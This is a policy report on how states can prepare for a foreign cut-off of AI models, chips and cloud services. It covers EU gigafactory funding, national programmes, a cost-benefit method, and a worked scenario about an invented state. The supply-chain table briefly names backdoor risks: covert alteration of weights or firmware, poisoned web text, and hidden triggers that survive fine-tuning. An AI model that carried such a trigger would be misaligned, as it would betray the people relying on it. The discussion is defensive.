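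Engineers can adapt an open-weight model by training it further on the country's laws, language and documents. This takes far less computing power than building a model from scratch. It also lets the state keep improving the model if the developer stops publishing new ones, although it can't make an old model much more capable.

A national model, which the state or a local company trains from scratch, removes dependence on a foreign developer. It is also a continuing expense, because a model falls behind within months unless its developer keeps training new versions.

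A national cloud offers domestic computing power to many ministries, hospitals and companies. The European Commission estimates that each of its planned "gigafactories", very large AI data centres, needs at least €4–5 billion. Local ownership doesn't fully protect customers from foreign pressure, as the International Criminal Court found when the locally owned provider ProcoliX dropped it.

A country that designs its own accelerators can hold the key that signs their firmware, so its engineers can keep issuing fixes. France's SiPearl and the UAE's Mastiska both market their designs as sovereign hardware. A first design can cost less than a large cloud, but a competitive product needs frequent new generations and software that developers want to use. Most designers also rely on foreign factories, which can be subject to American export law.

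Chip making costs the most. The United States is spending nearly $12 billion to reproduce advanced Taiwanese production in Arizona, according to the World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty*, and the finished plant will still be a generation behind TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

In the table, each row assumes that the state has also taken the steps above it.

| Step | Acts it prevents | Acts it leaves |
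|---|---|---|
| Local hosting | Ending the service; openly limiting it | Refusing new chips; refusing updates and repairs; covert alteration through weights, updates or firmware |
| Adapting open weights | No further act, but refusing new model versions does less harm | The same acts; a hidden trigger may survive the extra training |
| National model | Refusing new model versions; covert alteration by a foreign developer | Refusing new chips, firmware and repairs; covert alteration through firmware or poisoned web text |
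| National cloud | Ending or limiting the service, now for many more users | The same acts as for a national model |
| Chip design | Refusing firmware updates; covert alteration through foreign firmware | Refusing to make new chips or replacement boards; covert alteration at the foreign factory |
| Chip making | Refusing new chips and boards, while the factory's machines work | Refusing new machines, parts and servicing for the factory |

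### National programmes

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the order against Anthropic, the European Commission proposed a package of technology-sovereignty measures. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) gives the main sums as €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres by 2036, and €100 billion for cloud, AI and gigafactories. Most of this is money the EU still hopes to attract.

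The gigafactories are the furthest advanced. The EU wants four sites with at least 75,000 accelerators each and three with at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reports that about €10 billion should come from public budgets and €20 billion from private investors. But only about €1 billion of EU money is firm, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Member states are expected to match it, and the rest of the public money depends on an EU budget that they haven't yet agreed on.

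Governments promise to buy computing time once a site is running, instead of paying for construction. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU's promise is capped at 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment. For a site with €3 billion of equipment, the EU can commit up to €510 million, and member states must at least match the EU's commitment. The builders need other customers for the remaining capacity. The tender allows large American cloud companies to be those customers and exempts the services they run there from the site's sovereignty conditions. If these companies left, a site that relied on their contracts could keep its chips but run out of money to operate them.

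The chips will come mainly from abroad too. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*.

Bids for the EU's AI gigafactories were originally due on 12 November. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving none. The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because bidders had three weeks left and little reason to submit early. In November the EU's supercomputing body extended the deadline for one of the tender's two lots to 4 February 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)).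 The winners are expected to open their sites within 18 months of selection, so few are likely to be running before late 2028.

Europe has 19 smaller "AI factories" attached to its supercomputers. One of these supercomputers, Germany's JUPITER, is among the world's ten most powerful, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

The budgets of other programmes are hard to compare, because some include private money and others are spread across state-owned companies.

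| Programme | Money | Hardware | Models | Results by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | About €1bn of EU money firm, out of a hoped-for €30bn | Mostly American chips | Computing time for European developers | No site chosen yet |
| France: Mistral | Private company | Mostly Nvidia | Its own, many with open weights | About $400m in annualised revenue by February |
| Switzerland: Apertus | Public research funds | Nvidia chips in a Swiss supercomputer | Up to 70 billion parameters | Published in 2025 with open weights and training data |
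| United Kingdom | £1.1bn for computing; £500m for a Sovereign AI Unit | Mostly imported | Investment in British start-ups | Unit launched in April |
| India | $1.1bn mission | Over 38,000 imported accelerators | Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model, among others | Subsidised computing at about 65 rupees an hour |
| South Korea | State funding and computing power | Imported accelerators with Korean memory | Five teams chosen to build national models | Strong position in memory chips |
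| United Arab Emirates | State-backed companies | American chips under licence | Falcon | Falcon published; OpenAI's first big foreign data-centre partner |
| Saudi Arabia | State-backed companies, chiefly Humain | American chips under licence | ALLaM, an Arabic model | Chip agreements with the United States |

These programmes have made much more progress on models than on hardware. Sacra's *From Infrastructure to Intelligence Sovereignty* reports that Mistral sells models that governments can run on their own premises, so a customer could keep using one if Mistral closed or a government ordered it to stop supplying customers. Outside France, though, Mistral is a foreign supplier. Apertus is much less capable than the best models, but researchers can search its published training data for poisoned documents, which they can't do with most models from large companies.

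Of the UK's £1.1 billion, £750 million is for a national supercomputer, including £400 million for specialist chips, according to Computer Weekly's *Data dive* (2026). Another £120 million programme supports British chip design and testing. These sums could give British researchers a useful reserve of computing power, but they are small compared with the cost of a competitive chip industry. India has paid for local models, but its government platforms still run on Amazon's cloud, according to Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom*. The models therefore do little to protect those platforms from a cut-off.

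South Korea has more bargaining power than most importing states because its companies SK Hynix and Samsung supply most of the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need. In *Visions of Sovereign AI*, Brause and Mulani judge countries on how far they control their AI and how well they could keep it running through a shock. They class South Korea as partially sovereign, along with Japan, the Netherlands, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have energy and money, but their plans still depend on American chip licences.

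### China's domestic chips

China has gone furthest towards replacing foreign accelerators. Its limits on buying Nvidia's chips gave Huawei and other Chinese makers a large guaranteed market, which few importing states could offer.

Production has been a bottleneck. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the US export-control agency, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Some private estimates were several times higher, partly because Huawei had a stock of chip parts that TSMC had made.

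Huawei makes up for slower chips by linking more of them. In April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis compared its CloudMatrix system, which has 384 chips, with an Nvidia system of 72. Huawei's could do about 300 million billion operations a second and Nvidia's 180 million billion. The speed of each Huawei chip, as a share of the Nvidia chip's, was therefore

(300 ÷ 384) ÷ (180 ÷ 72) ≈ 0.31

Huawei's system drew about 559 kilowatts and Nvidia's 145. Huawei's did more computing, but it used roughly 2.3 times as much electricity for the same amount of work. China has plenty of power, so it can accept this inefficiency, but a small state with expensive electricity would find that harder. Both companies have since announced newer products, so the gap may have changed.

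China's wider effort has cost far more than electricity. According to the World Economic Forum article, China has spent $150 billion, partly to reproduce ASML's lithography machines, and Chinese firms remain several generations behind. Chinese buyers still want foreign chips, whether licensed or smuggled.

Brause and Mulani nevertheless rank China as fully sovereign, while the World Economic Forum article treats it as proof that full sovereignty is unattainable. They differ because they measure different things. China can train and run capable models without a foreign company's permission, and its best open-weight models are only months behind American ones. But it can't yet make chips as good as Nvidia's, and many of its factories use foreign machines whose servicing the MATCH Act would restrict.

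### Sovereignty for sale

Most governments buy their sovereign AI from large American companies. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford study by Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), reviews what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell as sovereign AI. It concludes that the products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on the sellers. The study relies on public announcements and product descriptions rather than tests of the systems, but these sources are enough to show who supplies what.

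Nvidia sells "AI factories", ready-made data centres with chips, networking and software. Meinhardt and colleagues found them in 25 countries and cite reports that sovereign AI accounts for about $30 billion, or 14 per cent, of Nvidia's revenue. A local telecoms company often runs the site and keeps the data in the country. This reduces dependence on foreign cloud companies, but switching to another maker's chips later could require extensive software rewrites. Export controls can also delay the purchase, as they did when Kazakhstan ordered its first supercomputer.

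OpenAI had 18 national partnerships by June 2026, about half of them linked to Stargate, its data-centre project. Partners get versions of its models adapted to their language and needs, but can't inspect or modify the underlying systems. Planned data centres may also not be built. OpenAI has shelved Stargate UK, which the British government had counted on for its AI plans.

Cloud companies offer stronger local controls, and Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services. But Meinhardt and colleagues treat such promises as an implicit admission that American jurisdiction still applies.

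Local alternatives often depend on foreign technology too. Sovereign Australia AI plans a model for Australian users but relies on Nvidia's chips, and most companies that adapt AI to a local language start from American open-weight models. However, a developer cannot withdraw a model that has already been downloaded, so relying on open-weight models weakens a state's position less than relying on a foreign cloud.

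The Stanford institute has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and one of the study's authors is a consultant for Google. These ties would be more likely to soften the study's criticism than to sharpen it, so they are a reason to be more careful with its advice that governments accept some dependence on American suppliers than with its criticism. The study also credits the companies with benefits, including giving many local developers their first access to accelerators.

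### The case against building at home

Jacob Helberg's criticism of technological sovereignty carries little weight on its own, because he serves the American government, which wants allies to keep buying American technology. Others support the same criticism with better evidence.

National programmes can duplicate each other. Tabassi (2026) warns in *Is AI sovereignty possible?* of stranded public investment, such as a data centre built for a national model and then hardly used. According to Quartz, Amazon and Microsoft can often deliver the same computing power faster and more cheaply because they buy enough chips to bargain with Nvidia. A state that builds its own capacity pays this extra cost every year, even if no one ever cuts off its access to foreign AI.

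Domestic products may also be worse. Suppose a weaker model costs each of 10,000 civil servants ten minutes a week. Over 45 working weeks, at €40 an hour, the loss is

10,000 × (10 ÷ 60) × 45 × €40 = €3 million a year

RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty* warns that suppliers sheltered from global competition may become uncompetitive. Companies that have to buy from them could then fall behind too. *Should the EU’s tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?* (Meyers, 2026) therefore approves of the Commission's decision to focus on government purchases and leave most private buyers alone.

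The broadest objection to building at home is that no state can control the whole supply chain. ASML's most advanced machines cost roughly $380 million each and depend on optics from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. The World Economic Forum article argues that such specialists improve together, so a country that copies today's technology will finish after the leaders have moved on. The Commission found in a recent tender for sovereign cloud services that no European company could meet the tender's strictest condition, which ruled out any hardware under non-European control.

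The article recommends that states become indispensable in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has with ASML. That may be good industrial policy, but the leverage it brings usually works too slowly to protect against a sudden cut-off. The US government has also pressed the Dutch government over where ASML may sell, even though ASML is indispensable.

### Partial independence and pooled projects

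Few programmes try to control the whole chain, and the objection to doing so is correct. A state preparing for a cut-off mainly needs to keep essential work going until it can find a replacement, and a model several months behind the best is good enough for much of that work. Hosting open-weight models locally removes the fastest threat, the closure of a service. The remaining threats, such as a refusal to sell chips or issue updates, usually take months or years to do serious harm. Local hosting and open weights therefore give a state most of the useful time for a small part of the cost of controlling the whole chain.

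Larger projects make more sense when states share them. In the Computer Weekly article, Andrew Wright, a specialist in international political economy, offers Airbus as a model. The European aircraft maker became a direct competitor of Boeing with decades of state support. Wright argues that Europe would need similarly concentrated funding for technology, and that small separate investments can't compete with American finance.

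Airbus is a better precedent for sharing costs than for catching up quickly, because an AI model may be out of date within a year, whereas an airliner can sell for decades. Airbus still buys American engines, so even this success brought only partial independence.

Some governments and companies have begun to pool their efforts. Nokia, Telia, the British company Nscale and two other firms have teamed up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic gigafactory (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). The EU and Canada plan to look together for alternatives to American technology, and Canada's Cohere is acquiring the German developer Aleph Alpha. If ten states split the cost of a €200 million-a-year model equally, each would pay €20 million a year.

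States that pool their efforts to build a model become foreign suppliers to one another. A German ministry that used a Canadian company's model would depend on Canadian law instead of American law. Every partner in a joint model should therefore hold a full copy of the weights, the training code and the rights to continue alone. The partners would still depend on Nvidia for chips, though they may get better terms by buying together.

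National interests can also divide the partners. Meyers notes that earlier national cloud schemes in the EU's largest countries benefited each country's own providers instead of creating one or two strong European companies. The EU's sovereign cloud purchases are also small. The Commission recently completed one worth €180 million, while member states have agreements worth at least €10.8 billion with the big American cloud companies.

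### Ranking functions

The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would require each member state to assess how badly a disruption or foreign access to data would affect each public activity that uses cloud computing. The state would then assign each activity an assurance level, and higher levels would require suppliers to be more independent of foreign control. The Commission expects this to close between 1 and 10 per cent of government cloud contracts to non-EU companies.

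An importing state can use a similar method for AI, and add the cost of the substitute. For each function, officials estimate three things:

- H, the harm from losing the function until a replacement works
- C, the yearly cost of keeping a domestic substitute, including any loss from its weaker performance
- p, the chance of a cut-off in a given year

If the substitute would prevent all the harm, it is worth its cost when p × H is greater than C, which is the same as

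H ÷ C > 1 ÷ p

Estimating H starts with how long the work can wait. According to figures cited in Raconteur's *Why Europe’s fears of a US tech kill switch*, 54 per cent of European companies could not operate for more than a day without their cloud service, and only 24 per cent have a plan for losing their usual AI tools.

The figures below are invented to show the method. The last row counts only the additional harm a national model would prevent in a state that already runs open-weight models.

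| Function or project | H | Domestic substitute | C | H ÷ C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing emergency calls | €300m | Open-weight model on two separate sites | €2m | 150 |
| Finding tax fraud | €50m | Existing software on the ministry's own servers | €0.5m | 100 |
| Drafting and translation | €4m | Small open-weight model | €0.2m | 20 |
| Future model versions | €20m | National model | €100m | 0.2 |

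If the same supplier state could cut off all of these, p determines how many the government should pay for but doesn't change their order. Past cases gave rough rates of 1.4 or 0.14 per cent a year. At 1.4 per cent, the government should pay for systems whose H ÷ C exceeds about 71, which are the emergency and fraud systems. If a dispute raised the risk to 10 per cent, the threshold would fall to 10, and the drafting system would qualify too. The national model would not qualify even if a cut-off were certain. It would need another justification, such as better service in the national language or a stronger domestic industry.

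At 0.14 per cent the threshold is about 714, and even the emergency system does not meet it. Few governments would accept that result, because people could die during an outage. For such functions, officials should set the longest outage they can tolerate and then choose the cheapest substitute that meets that limit.

The state should move to a more expensive step only if the extra harm it prevents justifies the extra cost. It also has to allow for building time. Relations with a supplier state can collapse in weeks, while a large data centre may take 18 months to build and a competitive chip industry many years. A state that waits for p to rise will therefore often have time only for local hosting.

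## Preparing for a cut-off, with a worked example

Local hosting is a quick defence only if staff have already chosen a model, found machines for it and practised the switch. To prepare, a government should list its critical functions, set the longest tolerable outage for each, identify the layer that fails first, assign a fallback, rehearse the switch and record what failed.

In this example, the government of an invented state, Lorvia, owns 10,000 imported Nvidia H200 accelerators. About 50,000 tax and health staff use one hosted model, and one foreign cloud company runs hospital bookings and benefit payments. All these suppliers are subject to the same supplier state's law. Lorvia's workloads and losses are invented, but the failure rates, chip speeds and prices come from published sources. Sums are in dollars.

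### From functions to fallbacks

Officials should start with what the public needs, such as a benefit payment that arrives on time, and then trace the systems that deliver it, including any AI tools that contractors use.

The people who do the work should set the longest tolerable outage by describing what would happen after an hour, a day, a week and a month. This limit can depend on the time of year. Lorvia's tax office can manage without its hosted model for 30 days in autumn but only five in the filing season.

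An outage also does harm after it ends. If tax staff get through 40 per cent of their normal work by hand, an 18-day outage leaves a backlog of 18 × 0.6 = 10.8 days' work. If they can then do 10 per cent more than normal each day, they need 108 days to clear it.

A disconnection test shows which layer fails first. Engineers then have to check that the fallback doesn't depend on that layer. If Lorvia's staff signed in to their reserve model through the foreign cloud, a cloud suspension would cut off the reserve model along with the main one.

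| Function | Longest tolerable outage | What fails first | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising records for emergency doctors | 4 hours | Hosted model | Doctors read the full records until an open-weight model is running on the state's chips |
| Hospital bookings | 1 day | Cloud login | Printed lists, then a copy of the system on state servers |
| Benefit payments | 3 days | Cloud login | Banks repeat last month's payments from a stored file |
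| Checking tax returns | 5 days in the filing season, otherwise 30 | Hosted model | Open-weight model; staff check the largest returns by hand |
| Flood forecasts | 6 hours | Parts in the state's own servers | Chips taken from university research |
| University research | 6 months | Parts in the state's own servers | None; it gives up chips to the other functions |

Some of the best fallbacks don't use AI. For example, a government could repeat last month's benefit payments. Some people would get the wrong amount, but officials could correct that later, and people would still have money for food in the meantime.

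### Eighteen days without the hosted model

Suppose the hosted model stops on a Friday evening and stays off for 18 days, as Anthropic's Fable 5 did in June 2026. Starting a replacement takes little time if engineers have already downloaded it. The cloud company Hyperstack had Kimi K3 answering requests eleven minutes after launch on 32 Nvidia H100s, at $64 an hour, but serving 50,000 people takes many more chips.

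Suppose each person sends 20 requests a day, or a million in total, and 15 per cent of them arrive in the busiest hour. Each request contains 8,000 tokens of documents and questions and gets an answer of 1,000 tokens. The replacement then has to process

150,000 × 9,000 ÷ 3,600 = 375,000 tokens a second

SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* reports 1,599 tokens a second per chip for requests of this size, when each user receives 50 tokens a second. At that speed, Lorvia would need 235 B200s. Lorvia's older H200s are much slower. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T — H200 vs MI300X* reports 370 tokens a second per H200, with each user receiving only 13 a second, so Lorvia would need 1,014 of them.

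It also needs spare chips to replace any that fail. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) estimates from two and a half years of records that large systems need 5 to 20 per cent extra capacity to cover failures. A 20 per cent margin raises the requirement to about 1,217 H200s, or 12 per cent of Lorvia's accelerators. The government can take these from university research for 18 days if its agreements with the universities allow it.

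This estimate would be badly wrong if it relied on a benchmark that doesn't resemble Lorvia's workload. In a test with coding agents, a newer B300 chip processed 63,313 tokens a second, which would suggest that Lorvia needs only six chips. But SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T — B300 vs H200* explains that most of each request in that test came from stored earlier results. Lorvia would get little of this benefit because tax returns and patient records differ from one request to the next.

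Using a smaller model would free many chips. Lambda, another cloud company, measured about 11,400 tokens a second for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a server with eight H100s. Forty such servers, or 320 chips, would cover Lorvia's busiest hour with the same margin. The tax and health services should find out before a cut-off which of their tasks the smaller model does well enough.

When the supplier restores the hosted model, staff should test it again before returning to it.

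### What standby capacity is worth

Lorvia could avoid disturbing the universities by keeping 288 B200s (36 servers) ready for a cut-off. SemiAnalysis puts the retail price of a B200 at $2.60 an hour:

288 × $2.60 × 8,760 hours ≈ $6.6 million a year

The largest cloud companies pay $1.73 an hour by the same estimate. In Epoch AI's model, a very large data centre costs $8.5 million a year per megawatt, which works out to about $2 an hour for a comparable chip. Renting without a long contract costs far more. Akash Network, which sells computing time, gives a median price of $6.22 an hour for August 2026, and Lorvia would pay $15.7 million a year at that price.

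Waiting until the cut-off to rent chips is cheaper but may not work. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes how hard it is to rent a cluster. The median hourly rental price of the newest chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. If an order cut off many countries at once, they would all be looking for chips in the same week.

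Suppose staff time, rehearsals and data copies cost another $0.6 million a year. Reserved chips then cost Lorvia $7.2 million a year in total, while sharing the universities' chips costs only the $0.6 million. Suppose also that each day without the hosted model costs the tax and health services $2 million, and that the fallback takes two days to reach full capacity and then prevents 90 per cent of the loss. In an 18-day cut-off it would save

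16 × $2 million × 0.9 = $28.8 million

Multiplying the saving by the yearly chance of a cut-off gives the most that Lorvia should pay each year for the fallback.

| Yearly chance of a cut-off | If it lasts 18 days | If it lasts 90 days | If it lasts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 per cent | $0.04m | $0.2m | $0.9m |
| 1.4 per cent | $0.4m | $2.2m | $9.1m |
| 5 per cent | $1.4m | $7.9m | $32.7m |
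| 20 per cent | $5.8m | $31.7m | $130.7m |

At a yearly chance of 1.4 per cent, the higher of the two rough rates from past cases, an 18-day cut-off doesn't justify even shared chips. A 90-day cut-off justifies shared chips but not reserved ones, and a year-long cut-off justifies both. For an 18-day cut-off, shared chips are worth their cost only if the yearly chance is above about 2 per cent, and reserved chips only if it is above 25 per cent.

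The length of the cut-off and the ability to share chips therefore affect the decision more than the price of a chip does. Lorvia should pay for sharing unless it is confident that a cut-off is unlikely and would be short. Doubling the daily loss has the same effect as doubling the probability, so an official who doubts the $2 million estimate can double or halve it and do the same to every figure in the table.

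Lorvia could also buy the 288 chips and use them every day instead of the hosted model. Its requests contain about 3.3 trillion tokens a year, so the $7.2 million is about $2.20 per million tokens. If the supplier charges more than that and the open-weight model does the work well enough, switching permanently would save money even without a cut-off.

### A day's notice from the cloud company

The foreign cloud company tells Lorvia on a Monday that it will suspend the state's account on Tuesday. The bookings and benefits systems hold 2 petabytes of data, and Lorvia's connection carries 10 gigabits a second. Copying everything would take

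2 × 10¹⁵ bytes × 8 ÷ 10¹⁰ bits a second = 1,600,000 seconds ≈ 18.5 days

By Tuesday Lorvia would have about 5 per cent of its data. If it already kept a copy at home and only 5 terabytes changed each day, it could fetch the last day's changes in 67 minutes. The copy must include user lists, system settings and decryption keys.

In a survey described by Blake (2026) in *Cloud Cutoff Would Paralyze 97% of IT Teams, Study Finds*, only 2.9 per cent of companies could move critical cloud work to another provider within 30 days. Another 47 per cent were still planning. The survey is linked to Red Hat, which sells software for moving work between clouds and so has an interest in showing that few companies are ready.

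The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to have plans for leaving technology suppliers that support critical functions. Under Article 28, firms must document and test these plans, review them periodically and identify alternative suppliers (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022). In November 2025, the EU's financial supervisors named 19 critical technology providers, including large cloud companies, for direct oversight (Leung, 2026, *Third-Party Risk*).

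DORA sets no single deadline for leaving a supplier. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* says the practical test is whether a firm can leave without causing a longer outage than the affected function can tolerate. It warns that lawyers often finish the contract and leave the technical staff with an impossible timetable.

Inspectors led by the European Central Bank have repeatedly found exit plans that were too general or untested, according to Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026). For example, a plan might promise to "migrate to a comparable provider" without specifying the provider, data format or date. Orbiq sells compliance products, but its examples are easy to check against a plan. Orbiq also advises comparing the time needed for a move with the transition period in the contract.

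Sanctions can override a transition period, so Lorvia needs one plan for an orderly departure and another for leaving without the supplier's help.

The German state of Schleswig-Holstein shows how much work even an orderly departure from a supplier takes. It is replacing Microsoft's office software with open-source products, and by late 2025 it had switched almost 80 per cent of its workplaces outside the tax administration to LibreOffice, according to It's FOSS's *Hurray! This German State Decides to Save €15 Million Each Year*. Heise's *Goodbye, Microsoft* reports that the state expected to save over €15 million in licence fees in 2026 and to spend €9 million on one-off investments that year. At that rate, the savings would cover the 2026 investment in about seven months, though this excludes what the state had spent earlier.

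The email system caused the most public trouble. According to slides published by DIHK, the umbrella body of Germany's chambers of commerce, the state moved 41,500 mailboxes and about 2,000 incidents were reported, or one for every 21 mailboxes. Staff spent more than 16,000 hours between January and August 2025 helping colleagues with the wider changes, roughly the full-time work of 15 people. In September 2025, the Schleswig-Holstein state chancellery told the state parliament that some press coverage was wrong or incomplete.

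If Lorvia's bookings and benefits systems have 30,000 users, the same rate would mean about 1,450 incidents. Schleswig-Holstein could spread its incidents over months while Microsoft's products still worked, but Lorvia would get most of its incidents in the first days, when its hospitals would also be working from printed lists. It therefore needs to train extra help-desk staff beforehand.

### Three years without chips, parts or updates

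In the longest scenario, the supplier state stops all sales of chips and parts, and all repairs and updates, for three years. Lorvia needs to know how many of its 10,000 accelerators would still work at the end.

Meta's 2024 report on training its Llama 3 model is a common starting point. On up to 16,384 H100s over 54 days, Meta counted 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from their memory, in the table reproduced by Lockwood. If each of these 220 interruptions had destroyed a different chip, the yearly loss would be

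220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9.1 per cent

After three years, 0.909³ ≈ 75 per cent of the chips would be left.

For that group of chips, 9.1 per cent is an upper bound, because many interruptions don't destroy anything. *Leto* (2026) cites reports that restarting the job on the same hardware fixed 22.7 per cent of failures at ByteDance and 73 per cent in a study of 256 GPUs. One faulty server can also cause several interruptions. In a later Meta training job, engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers.

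That later job, on about 32,000 GPUs, had a lower failure rate. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. GPUs or their memory caused 214 of the 678 interruptions. With eight GPUs in each server, the yearly rate is

2.3 × (214 ÷ 678) × 365 ÷ 8,000 ≈ 3.3 per cent

Another 122 interruptions came from devices on the server's internal connections, some of which were GPUs. Counting all 122 raises the rate to 5.2 per cent.

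Newer chips may fail more often. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records ten GPU errors in 55 days among 504 B200s in South Korea's sovereign AI project, equivalent to 13 per cent a year. But with so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 per cent, and Nvidia's standard remedy for all ten was a restart or reset.

*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a less reassuring figure from IBM, which reported hardware failures of 2 to 5 per cent a month, many of which needed the vendor's repair service. The figure covers hardware in general, not just accelerators, but a failed power supply or network card in one server can put eight working accelerators out of use.

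| Basis | Assumed loss | Lorvia's accelerators still usable after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's later job, GPUs and memory | 3.3 per cent a year | 9,040 |
| Meta's later job, plus all internal devices | 5.2 per cent a year | 8,520 |
| Meta's 2024 report | 9.1 per cent a year | 7,520 |
| IBM's lower figure, with no repairs | 2 per cent a month | 4,830 |
| IBM's higher figure, with no repairs | 5 per cent a month | 1,580 |

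The Meta jobs were too short to show how chips age. The best long-term record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes a failure rate of 0.3 a year from this record, which would leave about 41 per cent of chips working after three years. But Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, points out that over 95 per cent of Titan's best-cooled GPUs survived that long.

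The detailed data support the more optimistic reading. *SSH-Net* (2026) analysed nearly seven years of data on 19,319 Titan GPUs. Of these, 4,220 (22 per cent) had either of the two main types of failure, although some GPUs were in use for only part of that time. GPUs at the top of each cabinet, where the air was warmer, failed sooner. Lorvia can therefore extend the life of its chips without foreign help by improving its cooling and putting essential work in the coolest racks.

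Lorvia should plan on the 9 per cent rate and check that it could survive a loss of 2 per cent a month. Suppose its essential work, including the replacement for the hosted model, needs 3,000 accelerators now and 30 per cent more each year. After three years, that work will need 3,000 × 1.3³ ≈ 6,590 accelerators. At the 9 per cent rate, Lorvia will still have enough at that point, though universities will have lost most of their share. At 2 per cent a month, it will run short after about two years and five months.

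Buying more accelerators in advance would be an expensive way to close that gap. Power supplies, fans, network cards and disks are much cheaper, and spares could return whole servers to use. Engineers can also strip broken servers for parts, as Iran did with its F-14s. How well this works will depend on how easily they can move an accelerator from one server to another, which they should test before a cut-off ends warranty support.

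Hardware can also fail for lack of updates. Salpekar and colleagues describe a firmware bug that stopped some disks from saving new data. Meta could replace the disks or get a fix, but Lorvia could do neither once its spares ran out. It should buy disks from more than one maker and check that no licence or certificate expires within the three years.

### Rehearsing and recording what broke

West and Gologorsky (2026), in *Train as you fight*, argue that agencies need realistic exercises, as well as checklists and response plans, to find their blind spots before an attack. Public exercises usually concern attackers rather than suppliers. For example, *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn* (DiMolfetta, October 2026) describes a simulation of cyberattacks that disrupted civilian services without starting a war. A cut-off exercise could use the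 same format, with one team playing a supplier that has just received a government order.

The Korean project shows why a rehearsal has to be full scale. Its storage system worked in tests with two to four servers but became a bottleneck when 60 used it together. Training also stayed down for hours after engineers replaced some hardware, because nobody had renewed the GPU licences and the servers could not rejoin the cluster without them. The project solved this with licences that can move between machines, but in a real cut-off the supplier might refuse to issue them.

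When Lablup's engineers restarted training by hand, the interruption lasted a median of 3.3 hours but as long as 53, because some failures came at night or on a weekend. Lorvia should therefore hold at least one rehearsal on a Saturday, without warning the operators. Doctors should keep access to the hosted model during the rehearsal, in case the fallback delays care that a patient needs.

For each function, the record should give the planned and actual time to switch, the cause of any delay, who will fix it and when the team will test the switch again. Suppose Lorvia's emergency doctors get their replacement model after nine hours instead of four. Three of the extra hours passed because the only engineer with permission to stop the universities' jobs was absent, and two because the login system still relied on the foreign cloud. Lorvia can fix both problems without more chips. If the next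 rehearsal also misses the four-hour limit because the universities' jobs take too long to stop, Lorvia should reserve chips for the emergency doctors. They send about a fifth of the requests, so roughly 250 of its H200s would be enough.
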